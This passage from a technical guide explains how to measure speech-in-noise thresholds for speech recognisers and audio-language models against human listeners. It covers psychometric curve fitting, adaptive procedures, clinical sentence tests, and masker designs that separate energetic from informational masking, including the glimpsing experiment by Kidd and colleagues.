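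Model B has a threshold of −2.6 dB and a slope of only 3 points per dB. The thresholds differ by just 1.1 dB, but the slopes imply a large difference in easier conditions. At +6 dB, the fitted curves give 97% for Model A and 73% for Model B. Reporting only the thresholds would hide this difference, though a tester would need recordings at +6 dB to confirm it.

The straight-line method is easy to do by hand, but it gives too much weight to scores near 0% or 100% and fails at exactly 0% or 100%. A real analysis should use a maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the curve that makes the observed numbers of right and wrong words most probable.

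### Guessing and scores that never reach 100%

The formula above runs from 0% to 100%. That suits free transcription, where a blind guess is almost never right. With multiple-choice answers, guessing sets a floor, and *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the general form. With a logistic curve it becomes

p(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−k(x − x50)))

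where γ is the guess rate and λ is the lapse rate, the proportion of errors that remain however clear the sound is. The guess rate is 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. With four options and no lapses, the midpoint of the curve lies halfway between 25% and 100%, at 62.5%. If Model A took such a test and the tester read off the SNR for 50% correct, the result would be 1.8 dB too low, and the model would look better than it is.

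For an audio-language model, the real floor may be well above one divided by the number of options, because the model can sometimes work out the answer from the question alone. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight such models on three benchmarks and found that they kept 60–72% of their scores without any audio. The tester should therefore measure the floor by running the questions without the speech, once in silence and once with the noise alone.

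A recogniser that struggles with a talker's accent may miss a fifth of the words even in quiet, which puts its ceiling at 80%. If Model A had that ceiling, the midpoint of its curve would be at 40%, and it would need an SNR 1.4 dB above x50 to get half the words right. The tester has to state which of the two points is the threshold. *Discrimination loss vs. SRT* (2025) describes a similar choice in clinics, where sentence tests usually aim to find the threshold and single-word tests usually aim to find the highest score a patient can reach. A model's report should include both the threshold and the ceiling, since a low ceiling indicates a problem that removing the noise would not fix.

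### Fixed levels and adaptive procedures

The simplest way to measure the curve is to choose several SNRs beforehand and test a batch of sentences at each. Kidd and colleagues used six SNRs per condition and scored 80 words from each listener at each one. Stronks, van Deurzen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Speech Material and Scoring Method on Psychometric Curves*, used seven: the threshold they expected from earlier research, and SNRs 3, 6 and 9 dB above and below it. Some people with typical hearing had such steep curves that the researchers needed extra measurements close to the threshold.

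An adaptive procedure uses each answer to choose the next SNR. *Listening in Noise Remains a Significant Challenge for Cochlear Implant Users* describes one for five-word Hebrew sentences that starts at 0 dB. After each sentence, the SNR rises by 4.5 dB if the listener gets one word right, rises by 1.5 dB if they get two, and falls if they get three. The SNR soon stays close to the level at which the listener gets half the words right.

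Other rules settle at other scores. *Development of a Speech Intelligibility Test for Children in Swiss German Dialects* proposes lowering the SNR by N dB after a correct word and raising it by M dB after a wrong one. The level stops drifting when the average step down equals the average step up:

p × N = (1 − p) × M, so p = M / (N + M)

If the upward and downward steps are equal, the procedure settles at 50% correct. If the upward step is three times the downward one, it settles at 75%. The Swiss developers aim for 60–75%, because children who fail half the time lose motivation.

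An adaptive procedure can also estimate the slope if it follows two targets. *Speech Recognition and Listening Effort in Cochlear Implant Recipients and Normal-Hearing Listeners* tracked the SNRs for 19% and 81% correct within a single list of 30 German sentences, using steps that shrank from 1.5 dB to 0.25 dB. On a logistic curve, these two points are equally far from the midpoint, so their average gives the threshold and their separation gives the slope. If a listener reached 19% at −9 dB and 81% at −5 dB, the threshold would be −7 dB and the slope about 18 percentage points per dB.

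Adaptive procedures became popular because they save listeners' time. *Streamlining experiment design in cognitive hearing science using OpenSesame* points out that fixed levels are inefficient when the researcher wants only one point on the curve. Models do not get tired, so fixed levels usually suit them better. Every model receives the same files, which allows item-by-item comparison, and the tester can later refit the data with a different floor or scoring rule. Fixed levels can also expose an oddly shaped curve, for example if a recogniser begins to repeat itself at one SNR. An adaptive procedure assumes that a higher SNR always makes a correct answer more likely, and it may return a reasonable-looking threshold even when that assumption is false.

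An adaptive run is still a good way to find the right range before choosing fixed levels. It also makes sense when a model is slow or expensive and there are many conditions to test. Either way, the levels near the threshold must be close together. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports tests in white noise at −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 dB. The accuracy of two models, Audio Flamingo 3 and a Qwen2.5 model, held down to 0 dB and then fell sharply. Model A in the invented example goes from 80% to 12% within 9 dB, so levels 10 dB apart could miss nearly all of a curve like that.

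A recogniser often returns the same transcript every time it receives the same file, so the tester needs new sentences or new stretches of noise to gain information from further trials. People improve with practice. *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test* gives an average threshold of −6.7 dB from an adaptive procedure and −7.2 dB from fixed levels. The researchers attribute the difference partly to practice, because the listeners did the fixed levels later in the session. An audio-language model might also learn the vocabulary from earlier sentences in the same conversation, so each sentence should go in a new conversation.

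### Clinical sentence tests

Audiologists already measure thresholds with carefully recorded sentences, and the matrix test is especially useful for models. Each sentence has five words in a fixed order, such as name, verb, number, adjective and object, with ten choices for each position. The 50 words can form 100,000 sentences, such as "Lucas buys ten red bicycles". The sentences are grammatical, but no word helps predict the next. Listeners can hardly memorise so many combinations, so clinics can reuse the test, although people still improve somewhat as they get used to the words.

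Listeners can often guess words in everyday sentences from context. In Stronks and colleagues' example, "The airport was closed because of the bad weather", a listener who catches "airport" and "weather" can easily guess "closed". A recogniser can do the same, so a low threshold on such sentences may come from handling noise well or from predicting words well. Matrix sentences remove most of the benefit of predicting words. According to *Interactive spatial speech recognition maps based on simulated speech recognition experiments* (2021), a tester can also restrict a recogniser to valid matrix sentences, and its score then depends mainly on how well it processes the sound.

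A general recogniser such as Whisper can write any word, and its decoder may replace an odd sentence with a more usual one. Human listeners, in contrast, often know the test's vocabulary. Stronks and colleagues gave theirs a sheet with all 50 words during practice, and the listeners in Kidd and colleagues' experiment chose their answers from a grid of possible words. Unpredictable sentences remove the help of context, but a small, familiar vocabulary still helps the listeners and not the recogniser.

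The effect of familiarity can be large. *DARF* (2020) discusses FADE, a system that predicts listeners' thresholds by training a recogniser on the same speech recordings used in the test, mixed with different stretches of noise. This completely removes the gap between the recogniser and people. The method suits FADE, which represents a listener who knows the material, but it would be a misleading measure of how well a recogniser handles new speech. To make a comparison fairer, a tester can include the 50 words in an audio-language model's instructions. With a plain recogniser, the tester can instead recruit listeners who have not seen the list.

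Clinical tests also tend to have steep curves, which make thresholds more precise. *The Effect of Age, Type of Noise, and Cochlear Implants* reports slopes of 17.1 points per dB for the German matrix test and 10.3 for the HINT, which uses everyday sentences. A 5-point error in a score near 50% shifts the threshold by about 0.3 dB on the German test and 0.5 dB on the HINT. The same error would shift it by 1.7 dB for Model B, whose slope is 3 points per dB. A list long enough for people may therefore be too short for a model.

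People and models must also be scored in the same unit, whether words or whole sentences. At the level where a listener gets half the words right, only about 3% of five-word sentences are entirely correct, assuming that errors on each word are independent. Stronks and colleagues recommend scoring the Dutch–Flemish matrix test by word.

### Whisper's thresholds in German, English and reverberant rooms

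Hoffner and colleagues measured thresholds for several sizes of Whisper with speech material that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. By that standard, the largest model was mildly hearing-impaired on unpredictable US English sentences. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German. Its gap of at least 5.9 dB in reverberant rooms was also for German, with noise from a particular position.

These differences are large. On a curve as steep as the human one for the German matrix test, a drop of 4.9 dB takes a listener from recognizing 50% of the words to about 3%. Stronks and colleagues cite an average gap of roughly 5 to 6 dB between cochlear implant users and people with typical hearing, which is close to Whisper's gap in reverberant rooms.

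Reverberation is sound that continues to reach a listener after bouncing off walls and other surfaces. It smears each syllable into the next and fills the short gaps in the noise where a listener could otherwise hear the target speech. Because the reflections are copies of the speech, the SNR does not fully describe the difficulty. A recording made in a church can be harder to understand than one made in a carpeted bedroom at the same SNR.

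To add reverberation to a test, the tester starts with the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes a microphone would pick up after a single sharp click. Convolving dry speech with this response adds a delayed, weaker copy of the speech for each echo. The noise needs its own impulse response because it comes from a different place. The tester then mixes the two and measures a threshold for each room, with the same sentences without reverberation as a control. The report should state whether the SNR was calculated before or after adding reverberation, since the room can change the speech and noise levels by different amounts.

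Without a control in the same language, a gap between Whisper and human listeners in a reverberant room can have several causes. Hoffner and colleagues' room results are for German, on which Whisper already does worse. If its 4.9 dB disadvantage in German is the same in rooms, and people find the two languages equally easy, only about 1 dB of the 5.9 dB gap remains. Some of that could arise because people use two ears, while Whisper takes one channel. The result is still good evidence that a German speaker in an echoing room would find Whisper much worse than a human listener, but it doesn't show that reverberation is the main reason.

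Thresholds may depend on the talker as well as the language. The Arabic test's developers cite a finding by Hochmuth and colleagues that thresholds can differ by up to 6 dB between talkers. To separate the two effects, a tester would compare the model with people on the same recordings in each language, and preferably record bilingual talkers in both.

Hoffner and colleagues also estimate, from the difference between languages, that the same model could beat normal-hearing listeners on US English without reverberation. That is hard to reconcile with its mild impairment on US English sentences. The impairment deserves more weight because it was measured directly, while the estimate is an extrapolation. However, Patman and Chodroff found that Whisper large-v3 beat British listeners in steady noise, with sentences that were also hard to predict. One possible explanation is that people in clinical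 tests usually practise with a limited vocabulary.

### Errors in the sound files

An error in the SNR shifts the whole curve. If half of a speech file is silence and the tester averages over the entire file, the measured speech level is 3 dB too low, and the real SNR during the words is 3 dB higher than the label. Testers usually avoid this by measuring the level only where someone is speaking. Software can also introduce errors. *Subjective Evaluation of DNN AND Auditory-Model-Based Hearing-Loss Compensation* (2026) reports that a bug in the public mixing script for Microsoft's DNS Challenge, a noise-removal competition, makes the SNR 1 dB too high on average. Near the threshold of the German matrix test, a 1 dB change shifts the score by 17 percentage points. Testers should measure the SNR of some finished mixtures.

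The overall level of the recording can affect the score even when the SNR is correct. *Moonshine* (2024) reports that Whisper's accuracy varies with input level. The paper's own small recogniser, Moonshine Base, made fewer errors than Whisper over most of the range, but more once the recordings were over 40 dB quieter than the originals. A tester who lowers the SNR by turning the speech down may therefore measure sensitivity to quiet speech as well as to noise.

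Level normalisation scales every file to the same overall level, so the speech gets quieter as the SNR falls, although the SNR itself is unaffected by the scaling. At an SNR of 0 dB the speech is 3 dB below the level of the mixture, and at −9 dB it is 9.5 dB below. To check whether this difference in speech level affects the model, the tester can run the clean speech at both levels.

Clipping happens when a mixture exceeds the largest value the file can store, which flattens the peaks and distorts the speech. It is most likely at low SNRs, where the added noise is loud, so it can make a model's curve look steeper than it is. Turning the whole mixture down before saving it prevents clipping and leaves the SNR unchanged.

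Many phones and voice apps use automatic gain control, which turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. If a file begins with speech, the gain may still be changing during the first words. Stronks and colleagues started the noise two seconds before each sentence so that the gain control in the cochlear implants could settle. They also switched off the implants' noise reduction so that it wouldn't change the SNRs they had set. To test the model alone, researchers should send it the files directly. To test a finished product, they should leave its processing on and attribute the threshold to the product.

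Many products also have a speech detector that decides which audio the model receives. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) used recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. A version of Whisper whose speech detector discarded some of the audio had a word error rate of 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispered speech. Deleted words accounted for 39.1 points of the higher figure. A detector that discards speech in noise would similarly raise the measured threshold, even though the recogniser never received the missing words.

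### Extra words and familiar sentences

A psychometric function stays between 0% and 100%, but insertions can push word error rate above 100%, which makes word accuracy negative. De Oliveira and colleagues found that the Whisper models left out fewer words than the other recognisers they tested, but inserted the most words at low SNRs. One extreme failure can shift a threshold. If 99 transcripts each have a word accuracy of 50% and one has Whisper's worst score of −2,061%, the average falls to 29%. With Model A's slope, that would move the threshold by more than 2 dB.

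It is safer to fit the curve to the proportion of spoken words the model got right, which cannot be negative, and to plot insertions separately for each SNR. Insertions still need to be reported because a model that makes many guesses will get some words right by chance.

The test should also include recordings of noise without speech, because any words the model transcribes from them are invented. Audio-language models need the same check on their explanations. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, the models sometimes gave reasons based on sounds that were not there when tested at −20 dB, where the original recording is almost impossible to distinguish from noise.

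Finally, the test sentences may already be in the model's training data. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, for sentences from two popular speech benchmarks. They found 6,873 of 11,126 sentences from LibriSpeech, which uses audiobooks, and 10,388 of 32,796 from the English part of Common Voice, which uses many sentences from Wikipedia. A language model can therefore have been trained on the correct transcript without being trained on the recording.

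To measure the effect, Tseng and colleagues trained language models with and without the relevant books and built recognisers from them. Recognisers with the larger language model gave higher probabilities to sentences from its training data, but their error rates barely changed. On the clean LibriSpeech test set, the word error rate for those sentences was 3.50% with the books and 3.94% without, while on the harder test set it was slightly worse with the books. These recordings had no added noise, and the effect could be larger near a threshold, where less of the speech is audible and a recogniser may rely more on how probable a sentence is. New matrix sentences, drawn at random and spoken by new talkers, would largely avoid the problem.

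## Choosing competing sounds that separate two kinds of masking

A speech reception threshold describes performance in one kind of noise. Testers often use white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at every frequency, because it is easy to generate. In a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz, half of the noise's power lies above 4,000 Hz, where speech has little power. White noise also has no pauses that would let a listener catch a word, and no voice that could be mistaken for the target's. The noise in a crowded room differs in all these ways. White noise therefore tests some energetic masking and almost no informational masking.

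People also find white noise comparatively easy. *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures* (2020) reports human thresholds of −8.8 dB in white noise and −4.8 dB in babble, the sound of many people talking at once, with speech-shaped noise in between. A model that does well in white noise may therefore do badly in a café. But a test in café noise alone would not show whether the model missed words because the noise covered them or because it confused them with the other voices. To find out, a tester needs several competing sounds that differ in known ways.

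### A ladder of maskers

| Competing sound | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speech-shaped noise | Quiet | The cost of covering the frequencies of speech |
| Noise that rises and falls like speech | Steady noise | The benefit of gaps |
| Babble of many talkers | Steady noise | The effect of voices when few gaps remain |
| Time-reversed talker | Noise that rises and falls like speech | The effect of a voice without words |
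| Foreign-language talker | Time-reversed talker | The effect of natural speech without familiar words |
| Different-sex talker, same language | Same-sex talker, same language | The benefit of a different voice |
| Same-sex talker, same language | Reversed and foreign-language talkers | The effect of words the listener understands |

The target sentences, the masker's average level and, as far as possible, its average spectrum should stay the same throughout. The reversed and foreign-language talkers should be the same sex as the target talker, because otherwise the voice changes along with the words. When a change of masker lowers the threshold, hearing researchers call the drop "release from masking". If a listener's threshold is −2 dB against a same-sex talker and −11 dB against a different-sex talker, the release is 9 dB.

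The series of maskers does not run from easy to hard. *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures* (Castro Martinez, Spille and colleagues, 2022) gives thresholds from an experiment by Schubotz and colleagues, in which eight people with normal hearing listened to German matrix sentences. Each masker had a version based on female speech and one based on male speech.

| Masker | Female version | Male version |
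|---|---|---|
| Steady speech-shaped noise | −7.5 dB | −8.2 dB |
| Noise that rises and falls like speech | −14.1 dB | −14.9 dB |
| The same, with gaps at different times in different frequency bands | −9.2 dB | −9.3 dB |
| One talker, converted to noise | −19.1 dB | −18.0 dB |
| One talker | −22.6 dB | −15.4 dB |

A single competing talker was 7 to 15 dB easier than steady noise. The talker may still have caused informational masking, because gaps in the talker's speech could have helped listeners more than the words confused them. The last two rows show the effect of the voice. Converting speech to noise keeps its slow rise and fall in each frequency band but removes the fine detail that carries pitch. After conversion, the female and male maskers differed by only 1.1 dB, compared with 7.2 dB for the real voices.

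### Listening in the gaps

When a masker briefly gets quieter, listeners catch glimpses of the target and can piece a sentence together from them. In Schubotz and colleagues' experiment, adding the rise and fall of speech to steady noise lowered the threshold by nearly 7 dB. Most of that benefit disappeared when the gaps came at different times in different frequency bands, because each gap then exposed only part of a speech sound instead of the whole sound.

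*The Effects of Sensorineural Hearing Impairment on Asynchronous Glimpsing of Speech* found a similar pattern in people with hearing loss. Their thresholds improved by an average of 8.0 dB when the gaps in the noise lined up across frequency, and by 2.4 to 5.9 dB when they did not. But cutting gaps into noise removes energy, and the lower overall level alone could have accounted for 3.2 dB of improvement. To measure only the benefit of the gaps, a tester should restore the noise to its original average level after adding them.

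The same problem affects some evidence on models. *Quieter Than the Room* (2026) compared dense and sparse background sounds in eight speech encoders. As the background got louder, dense sounds generally reduced performance more than sparse ones. But the study set the SNR by the parts of the recording where the background was active, so the denser sounds also added more energy overall. The result fits the idea that these encoders benefit from gaps, but it does not separate the effect of gaps from the effect of energy.

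The gaps in competing speech fill up as more people talk. Suppose, to simplify, that each competing talker has a 60% chance of leaving a given patch of time and frequency clear, independently of the others. The chance that the patch stays clear is then 36% with two talkers, 13% with four, and less than 2% with eight. Babble from enough people is therefore nearly as continuous as steady noise, and its individual sentences are hard to follow.

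Thomas, Galvin and Fu (2021), in *Interactions among talker sex, masker number, and masker intelligibility in speech-on-speech recognition*, measured this with ten listeners. As the number of competing talkers rose from one to four, the average threshold worsened from −14.1 to −3.5 dB. The researchers calculated the SNR from the combined maskers, so the higher total level of four voices does not explain the change. With reversed speech, the threshold worsened from −21.4 dB to −9 or −10 dB (the paper gives both figures). Reversed speech has no words to confuse listeners, so much of this loss probably came from the added voices filling gaps in the masking sound.

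### Words, languages and similar voices

Researchers have disagreed about whether intelligible maskers interfere with speech more than unintelligible ones. Kidd and colleagues quote George Miller, who concluded in 1947 that babble in an unfamiliar language masked English as well as English babble did, and that only the masker's spectrum was crucial. Several later experiments found little benefit from playing the masker backward, but others found improvements of more than 10 dB. Kidd and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how experimenters tell listeners which voice is the target. If the target is already easy to pick out, making the other voices unintelligible can't help much.

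A foreign language also sounds different from the listener's own. Gautreau, Hoen and Meunier (2013), in *Let's All Speak Together!*, asked 30 French students to write down French words heard in four-talker babble at an SNR of −5 dB. The babble was in French, Italian or Irish, and none of the students knew Italian or Irish. The students also heard words in noises that matched each language's babble in spectrum and in the rise and fall of its level, but contained no speech. They identified an average of 43% of the words in babble and 64% in the matched noises. Irish babble interfered less than French babble, but Italian babble interfered about as much as French.

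Words were also easier to hear in the matched noise made from Irish babble than in the noises made from the other two, so the advantage of Irish was at least partly acoustic. Without the matched noises, a tester could easily have credited the whole advantage to the unfamiliar words. In a second task, where students decided as quickly as possible whether they had heard a real word, only French babble interfered more than its matched noise.

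The foreign-language step needs extra care with models, because a model may be able to transcribe a language the listeners don't understand. Whisper, for example, transcribes many languages, so it may transcribe an Italian talker as well as an English one. The tester should choose a language unfamiliar to both the listeners and the model, and check the model by running it on the masker alone.

The final steps of the ladder depend on how similar the voices are. Thomas, Galvin and Fu (2023, *Effect of relative masker levels on speech recognition in two-talker maskers*) later asked 12 people to follow a man's voice. The average threshold was −20.3 dB against one woman, −11.5 dB against another man, and −2.9 dB against both at equal levels. Turning the competing man down to 9 dB below the woman improved the threshold to −9.5 dB, even though the SNR is calculated from both competing voices together.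 Listeners could largely ignore the louder woman but not the quieter man, so in a mixture of several voices, the one most like the target may cause most of the informational masking.

Using a single same-sex talker as the masker also makes thresholds less stable. The researchers note that between 0 and −10 dB, the target's level has little effect on how many words people understand, because a difference in loudness helps them tell the voices apart. An adaptive procedure can therefore settle almost anywhere in that range, so fixed levels are safer for this masker.

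### The experiment by Kidd and colleagues

None of these comparisons shows whether a masker interferes less because it covers less of the target or because listeners are less likely to confuse it with the target. Kidd and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

Six adults aged 21 to 30 with normal hearing listened for a woman whose five-word sentence began with the name "Sue". Two or four other people spoke different sentences at the same time. The listeners clicked on the words they heard, and the researchers scored the four words after the name. In the baseline condition, the competing talkers were also women, they spoke intelligibly, and all the voices came from straight ahead. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They replaced the competing women with men, played each of the competing women's words backward, or used headphones to simulate the competing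 women speaking from the left and right.

Each change made the task much easier. With two maskers, the release from masking was 21.4 dB for men's voices, 16.7 dB for reversed speech and 19.2 dB for separate positions. With four maskers, the releases were 14.0, 7.8 and 12.4 dB, respectively.

To find out how much of this came from better audibility, the researchers used ideal time-frequency segregation. They divided the sound into small tiles, using 128 frequency bands between 80 and 8,000 Hz and overlapping windows of 20 milliseconds. They kept a tile only if

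10 × log₁₀(T / M) ≥ 0 dB

where T is the energy of the target in that tile and M is the summed energy of all the maskers. They then rebuilt the sound from the remaining tiles of the mixture. The method is "ideal" because it needs separate recordings of the target and the maskers, which a listener never has.

Suppose the target is at 50 dB in one tile, and two maskers are at 44 and 46 dB. The maskers add up to 48.1 dB, so the tile is kept. If both maskers are at 49 dB, they add up to 52 dB and the tile is removed, even though the target is louder than either masker alone. The remaining tiles are the glimpses. They still contain a little masker energy because they come from the mixture, not the clean target.

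The researchers also took apart and rebuilt the natural mixtures in the same way but kept every tile, so any damage from rebuilding affected both versions. The table gives average thresholds as target-to-masker ratios, so the SNR is 3 dB lower than the listed ratio with two maskers and 6 dB lower with four.

| Competing talkers | Natural mixture | Glimpses alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women, same position | −0.4 dB | −30.6 dB | 30.2 dB |
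| Two men | −21.8 dB | −28.7 dB | 6.9 dB |
| Two women, reversed | −17.1 dB | −29.6 dB | 12.5 dB |
| Two women, separate positions | −19.6 dB | −29.4 dB | 9.8 dB |
| Four women, same position | 3.3 dB | −18.7 dB | 22.0 dB |
| Four men | −10.7 dB | −20.4 dB | 9.7 dB |
| Four women, reversed | −4.5 dB | −19.8 dB | 15.3 dB |
| Four women, separate positions | −9.1 dB | −19.9 dB | 10.8 dB |

Listeners did no better with the glimpses from mixtures containing men's voices, although they should have if those voices had helped by covering less of the target. With two maskers, the thresholds for glimpses differed by at most 1.9 dB, and the lowest came from the baseline, which was by far the hardest natural mixture. With four maskers, they differed by at most 1.7 dB. Six listeners are too few to rule out small differences in energetic masking, but differences of this size cannot explain releases of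 8 to 21 dB. About the same amount of usable speech was available in every condition, so the listeners' failure to use it in the baseline was informational masking.

The last column of the table includes some energetic masking as well as informational masking, because a loud tile can also mask its neighbours. In an earlier experiment with noise as the masker, Brungart and colleagues found that putting the discarded tiles back raised thresholds by about 3 to 5 dB. If the same correction applies here, informational masking accounts for 25 to 27 dB of the difference with two women in the same position, but only 2 to 4 dB with two men. The figures for separate positions are less certain, because listeners can detect some of the target even within a tile by comparing the sound at their two ears.

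Going from two maskers to four raised the thresholds for glimpses by 8 to 12 dB. The maskers' extra level explains only 3 dB of this, and the rest is consistent with the additional voices filling the gaps. The natural baseline rose by only 3.7 dB, possibly because listeners can follow the target by its loudness once it is the loudest voice.

When intelligible voices interfered, the listeners' wrong answers were often words from a competing sentence. When the competing voices were reversed, listeners gave such answers about as rarely as they would by guessing. Yet reversed speech caused more additional masking than men's voices or voices at separate positions did. A test that counts only words taken from the wrong talker would miss this interference.

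Thomas and colleagues suggest that reversed speech may also cause less energetic masking, because it leaves the beginnings of the target words more exposed. They base this on the overall loudness of one set of example sentences. Kidd and colleagues provide stronger evidence, at least for their recordings. They measured how well people understood the glimpses and found almost no difference between reversed and ordinary speech. Thomas and colleagues also found that a difference in sex between the target and competing talkers helped by about 8 dB against ordinary speech but made no significant difference against reversed speech. A tester therefore can't predict the combined benefit of two changes by adding their separate effects.

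With two reversed maskers, the six listeners' thresholds ranged from −21.6 to −9.5 dB. A model that falls within this range is not clearly better or worse than people, even if it differs from their average by several decibels. Listeners who did well with one cue tended to do well with the others. The correlations were at least 0.95, but they are probably too high because they combine the results for two and four maskers.

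### Running the comparison on a model

A tester can run the same comparison on a speech model with three versions of each sentence:

1. **Clean target:** the target sentence with no masker.
2. **Glimpses alone:** only the tiles in which the target is at least as strong as the combined maskers.
3. **Natural mixture:** the target and the maskers together.

All three should go through the same rebuilding step, which keeps every tile for the clean target and the natural mixture. The tester needs a separate recording of each voice, so ordinary recordings of busy rooms will not work.

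The scores below are invented. They show the percentage of target words that two models get right when two same-sex talkers compete with the target.

| Input | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean target | 96% | 96% |
| Glimpses alone | 90% | 58% |
| Natural mixture | 52% | 52% |

Both models score 44 percentage points lower on the mixture than on the clean target. Model C loses 6 of those points when given only the glimpses and the other 38 when the rest of the mixture is restored. The glimpses therefore contained enough of the target for Model C to recognize most of the words, but it did not use that information in the mixture. Model D loses 38 points on the glimpses and 6 more in the mixture. A closer microphone would help Model D by exposing more of the target, while Model C might gain more from a sample of the voice it should follow.

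Both models received identical files, so the maskers covered the same amount of speech for each. Model D's lower score for glimpses therefore means that either it is worse at working out words from fragments or the processing disrupts its recognition.

Steady noise serves as a control. Suppose the tester sets the noise level so that Model C again gets 90% from the glimpses, and it then gets 82% from the natural mixture of speech and noise. Returning the discarded tiles lowers the score by 8 points even without competing speech, so competing speech is the likely cause of only about 30 of the 38 points. This subtraction is rough, because a point near 100% is harder to gain than a point near 50%. Measuring a threshold for each version, as Kidd and colleagues did, gives differences in decibels that are easier to compare.

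The tester can then change one property of the masker. If replacing the same-sex talkers with different-sex talkers raises Model C's score in the mixture from 52% to 85%, while its score for the glimpses stays at 90%, the change has mostly reduced informational masking. If the score for the glimpses also rises, the new voices probably leave more of the target uncovered.

The instructions must stay the same in every condition. Kidd and colleagues point out that telling listeners to follow the only woman, or the voice straight ahead, would remove much of the informational masking and leave less for other cues to remove. A neutral cue, such as a name at the start of the target sentence, avoids this. But a plain recogniser takes no instructions, and if it transcribes every talker, it may get most of the target words right without selecting anyone. Its scores then measure word recovery, so the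 tester has to measure selection separately.

Placing the target speech and competing sounds at separate positions is useful only if the model receives more than one channel. If the software first combines a stereo file into one channel, a lack of benefit doesn't show whether the model can use location.

### Problems with glimpses

Glimpses sound unnatural because speech appears and disappears abruptly, leaving holes that ordinary recordings do not have. A model's training data may have contained nothing like them. Kidd and colleagues' listeners could adapt because they practised beforehand and received feedback after each answer, but a model with fixed weights has much less opportunity to adapt. A low score for glimpses may therefore come from the processing and not from missing speech. If a model does better on the natural mixture than on the glimpses, the tester should suspect the processing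 first.

One check is to fill the holes with steady noise instead of silence. If the score rises, the silence was part of the problem. Another is to turn tiles down instead of removing them. *A Competing Voices Test for Hearing-Impaired Listeners* gives a formula for this, called the ideal ratio mask:

weight = |S₁| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

Here |S₁| and |S₂| are the strengths of the target and the competing voice in a tile. The tile keeps two thirds of its strength if the target is twice as strong as the competing voice, and half if they are equal. The result sounds smoother but contains more of the competing voice, so it is a check on the glimpses rather than a replacement for them.

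A fixed criterion for keeping a tile, such as the 0 dB that Kidd and colleagues used, lets the glimpses show how much speech the masker covers at each SNR. *Impact of Mask Type as Training Target for Speech Intelligibility and Quality* explains that noise-reduction researchers usually set the criterion 5 dB below the SNR of the whole mixture to keep the speech intelligible. With that criterion, if the tester turns the target down by 10 dB, the ratio of target to masker falls by 10 dB in every tile, but so does the criterion, and the same tiles survive at every SNR.

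But 0 dB is not a natural boundary for a model. *A comparison of several computational auditory scene analysis (CASA) techniques* traces the method to human hearing, in which a stronger sound masks a weaker one within the same critical band, a narrow range of frequencies that the ear processes together. *Auditory information loss in real-world listening environments* (2019) adds that a sound can mask sounds just before or after it. A model's spectrogram has different bands and windows and does not reproduce these effects. A target 6 dB weaker than the masker in a spectrogram cell still raises the combined level there by about 1 dB on average, and a model might be able to use that. Wav2vec 2.0 takes the sound wave directly and has no fixed spectrogram.

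Energetic masking in a model must therefore mean loss of detail in the model's own input. If that input is a spectrogram, the tester can choose the tiles on the spectrogram's grid. Repeating the test with criteria of −6, 0 and +6 dB also helps to show whether the conclusion depends on the exact criterion. It does not if Model C scores well on the glimpses and badly on the mixture with all three.

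### Tests on speech models so far

No published study appears to have compared natural mixtures, glimpses alone and clean speech in a current speech recogniser or audio-language model, though several have run parts of the comparison.

The fullest comparison of maskers comes from Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*. They trained ten versions of a neural network to listen to a sample of someone's voice and then report one word that person said in a mixture, and they gave people the same task. Both people and networks did better against noise than speech, a different-sex talker than a same-sex one, and Mandarin than English. The listeners were native English speakers and the networks had trained on English speech, so Mandarin was a suitable foreign-language masker for both.

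These results show that a network can have a human-like pattern of release from masking without training on human answers. But none of the seven experiments presented glimpses alone, so they don't show how much of each benefit came from better audibility. Unlike ordinary recognisers, the networks choose from 800 words, receive two channels and have a built-in way of using the voice sample.

Bleeck (2026), in *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*, aimed to separate the two kinds of masking in wav2vec 2.0. The target was an English narrative, and the masker was another English talker, the same talker with the 1,000–4,000 Hz range scrambled, or steady speech-shaped noise. For every 20 milliseconds of sound, Bleeck calculated the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model was between possible letters. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 5 bits when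 all 31 symbols are equally likely.

At an SNR of 20 dB, the entropy was about 0.16 with the intelligible talker and 0.11 with either steady noise or the scrambled talker. Bleeck interprets the difference as pure informational masking. At 0 dB, the scrambled talker instead gave the higher entropy, 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the intelligible talker, which Bleeck attributes to the loss of gaps.

Entropy is a poor substitute for word scores because a model that confidently transcribed the wrong talker would have low entropy. The calculation also leaves out the symbol for "no letter" and rescales the other probabilities, so moments when the model gives "no letter" nearly all the probability can still count as uncertain. With another talker audible in the target's pauses, this could produce the gap at 20 dB. The drop in uncertainty after scrambling is worth following up, but the experiment used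 one narrative and did not test glimpses, so it doesn't establish that informational masking affects wav2vec 2.0.

Castro Martinez and colleagues used a recogniser to predict the human thresholds for their eight maskers. Its two versions had typical errors of 2.2 and 2.3 dB, much smaller than those of five established prediction methods. One version's largest error was 5.6 dB, for the single female talker. But the recogniser had been trained on matrix sentences mixed with the same eight maskers, so its training data included the voices it had to ignore. A general recogniser lacks this training, so its thresholds could be very different.

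Noever and McKee report that a recogniser often transcribed pieces of both speakers or gibberish when speech overlapped, and that separating the voices first improved its accuracy significantly. Separation software can only use what is in the mixture, so the recording must have contained more usable speech than the recogniser had extracted. We would expect this from informational masking, but a recogniser with no instruction to choose one talker could fail in the same way.

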